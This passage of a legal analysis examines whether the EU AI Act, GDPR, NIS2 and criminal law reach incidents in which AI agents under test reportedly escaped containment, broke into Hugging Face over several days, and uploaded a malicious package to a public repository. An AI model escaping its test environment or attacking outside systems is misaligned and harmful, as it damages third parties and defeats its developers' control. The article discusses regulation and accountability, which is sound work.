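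A court could still reconcile these passages with Article 2(8) in the companies' favour. It could hold that the duties begin when a provider releases a model, and that the provider must then deal with any risks that arose during development. That reading would give effect to both the word "development" in Article 55 and the exclusion for testing. The guidelines could not prevent this outcome, because they do not bind the courts.

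Bloomberg's sources described a narrower argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then challenge the company's judgement about risk, not its decision to run the test. Both companies already sell systemic-risk models in the EU, and both signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies have kept such commitments.

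Suppose OpenAI had assessed a model already on sale on the assumption that its test environments would contain any agent. The break-in at Hugging Face would have disproved that assumption. If OpenAI kept selling the model without reviewing its assessment, the Commission could allege a breach involving a released model. The Commission would have a harder case if the only faulty assessment was for an unreleased model, because OpenAI could again rely on Article 2(8).

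This argument would also help with a timing problem. The duties already applied in July, but the Commission could fine providers only from 2 August, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could object that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. The objection would be weaker if the company had failed to correct its risk assessment after 2 August.

### Harm outside the laboratory

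An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a different argument. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Euronews reported that the incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why regulators want to act, since the people harmed are no better off because the developer was only running a test. But the Act has no general rule that it covers any model that causes harm in Europe. Chapter V applies to providers that place models on the EU market. Article 3 defines this as supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face.

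The companies also have a good answer if the Commission argues that an escaped agent has been "put into service". That term applies to AI systems, not models, and means supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to apply the term to an agent that escapes during development.

The official's reference to the EU market resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes a significant impact on that market. But the definition determines which risks a provider must consider, not when its duties begin. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to foreign providers of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. The Commission could describe an agent's commands as output, but Article 2(8) excludes the testing of systems as well as models. Even without that exclusion, Article 2(1)(c) would apply only the rules for systems, not the duties in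 Article 55.

The official's statement is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's position on a model's life cycle. If the duties begin with pre-training, a provider could break them long before anything escapes. The Commission may mean that the duties apply during testing but that it will enforce them only when a test causes harm outside. That would be a choice about enforcement priorities, and the companies could still argue that the duties did not exist during testing.

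### A model already on the market

OpenAI's defence is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller technology companies, noted that Sol is "a released product, available in Europe", whose provider has duties under the Act. Article 2(8) excludes only testing done before a model reaches the market. If Sol was on sale in the EU when the test began, the exclusion should not cover OpenAI's testing of it.

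This is the Commission's best argument, because it does not depend on a broad reading of the Act. But it does depend on which models the developer chose for the test. If only unreleased models had taken part, the Commission would have had to rely on its weaker arguments. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

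OpenAI could argue that Sol was not yet available in the EU, that the unreleased model did most of the damage, or that the version in the test differed from the one it sold, for instance because engineers had removed safeguards. The Commission's guidelines would weaken the last argument, because they treat a model and the later versions its provider develops from the same pre-training run as one model, but a court might disagree. The Commission can ask OpenAI for release dates and logs that would settle the factual questions.

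A similar argument may work against Anthropic. The company found that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository in one of the incidents. But the Commission would first have to show that this restricted model was already on the EU market when the incident happened.

Even if the model was released, the Commission would still have to prove a specific breach, such as an inadequate risk assessment or a missing report. An attack by the model does not prove either, because Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks but does not make them liable for every harm. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that regulators may have to look at what a provider did to prevent an incident, not just whether it intended one.

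### Police, data protection and cybersecurity authorities

Article 2(8) requires developers to conduct excluded tests "in accordance with applicable Union law". Other authorities could therefore act even if the AI Office could not. By early December, no European police force, data protection authority or cybersecurity authority appeared to have publicly opened a case over these incidents.

**Police and prosecutors.** Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally break into an information system without permission. Prosecutors could have jurisdiction if the system was in their country, even if the attack came from the United States. They would mainly struggle to prove intent, because an AI agent cannot be criminally liable and its developer may not have wanted the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed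 that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Prosecutors might have a better case against a developer that knew its agents were attacking a real company and let them continue.

Hugging Face's complaint led to some police involvement. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident database, mentions the FBI. The Record noted in July that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint after OpenAI's explanation.

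**Data protection authorities.** If the agents reached personal data, the hacked organisation may have had to report a breach to its national authority. That authority could examine how well the organisation protected the data, and could also investigate the AI company if the company had obtained the data and the GDPR applied to its test. The GDPR may not have applied if an American company ran the test in the United States. It covers companies outside the EU mainly when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, and a hacking test does neither in the ordinary sense.

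A hacked organisation that NIS2 covers may have to report the attack, and the cybersecurity authority that enforces NIS2 can then order it to improve its defences. NIS2 gives that authority little power over AI developers, so the authority could find it easier to question the victim than the company whose agents carried out the attack.

The country where a victim is based therefore matters more to these authorities than to the AI Office. Hugging Face is an American company with an office in Paris, so French authorities might have a role. Ruby Central, which runs RubyGems, is also American. If one of the organisations that Claude entered were in Germany, German police could investigate that break-in regardless of whether the AI Act covered it. The Commission's question about EU victims could help identify such cases, but the AI Act does not require the Commission to refer them to the police.

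Victims could also sue. Gori mentioned the EU's new Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. But the directive covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a hacked company would have to rely on national law.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. A legal non-profit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls that case "completely without merit".

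### What would settle the question

Only the EU courts can settle whether the Act covers these tests. They would normally consider the question only if the Commission adopted a decision against one of the companies, such as a fine, and the company challenged it. A judgment could take years. If OpenAI or Anthropic instead offered commitments to improve its testing and the Commission accepted them, the case could end before the courts rule on the question.

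The Commission also has to choose which case to bring. A case about GPT-5.6 Sol and its risk assessment would be more likely to succeed, but the judgment might resolve little about unreleased models. A case based on the escape alone could settle that larger question, but the Commission would be more likely to lose and discourage companies from cooperating with later requests about testing.

Küsters proposed that the Commission use the Code, guidance or a dedicated mechanism to clarify how companies should report serious incidents during testing. He compared this to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. New guidance or an updated Code could be ready sooner than a judgment. But guidance cannot remove the exclusion in Article 2(8), and the Code binds only those who have signed it. Parliament and the Council would have to amend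 the Act to impose a clear duty on every developer.

The Commission has not asked for such an amendment. A spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office had the legal powers but needed political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately.

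There is a reasonable case for leaving tests outside the Act, because developers need to find dangerous abilities before release and might run fewer demanding tests, or disclose less about them, if every failure could lead to a fine. But the most demanding tests usually take place before release, when a model's abilities are least understood. According to Euronews, the scientific panel warned at its October meeting with Virkkunen that leading developers had inadequate security and safety practices, and it was concerned that many incidents might go unreported. A duty to report escapes, without automatic liability for the test itself, would address that concern and still leave developers free to run difficult tests.
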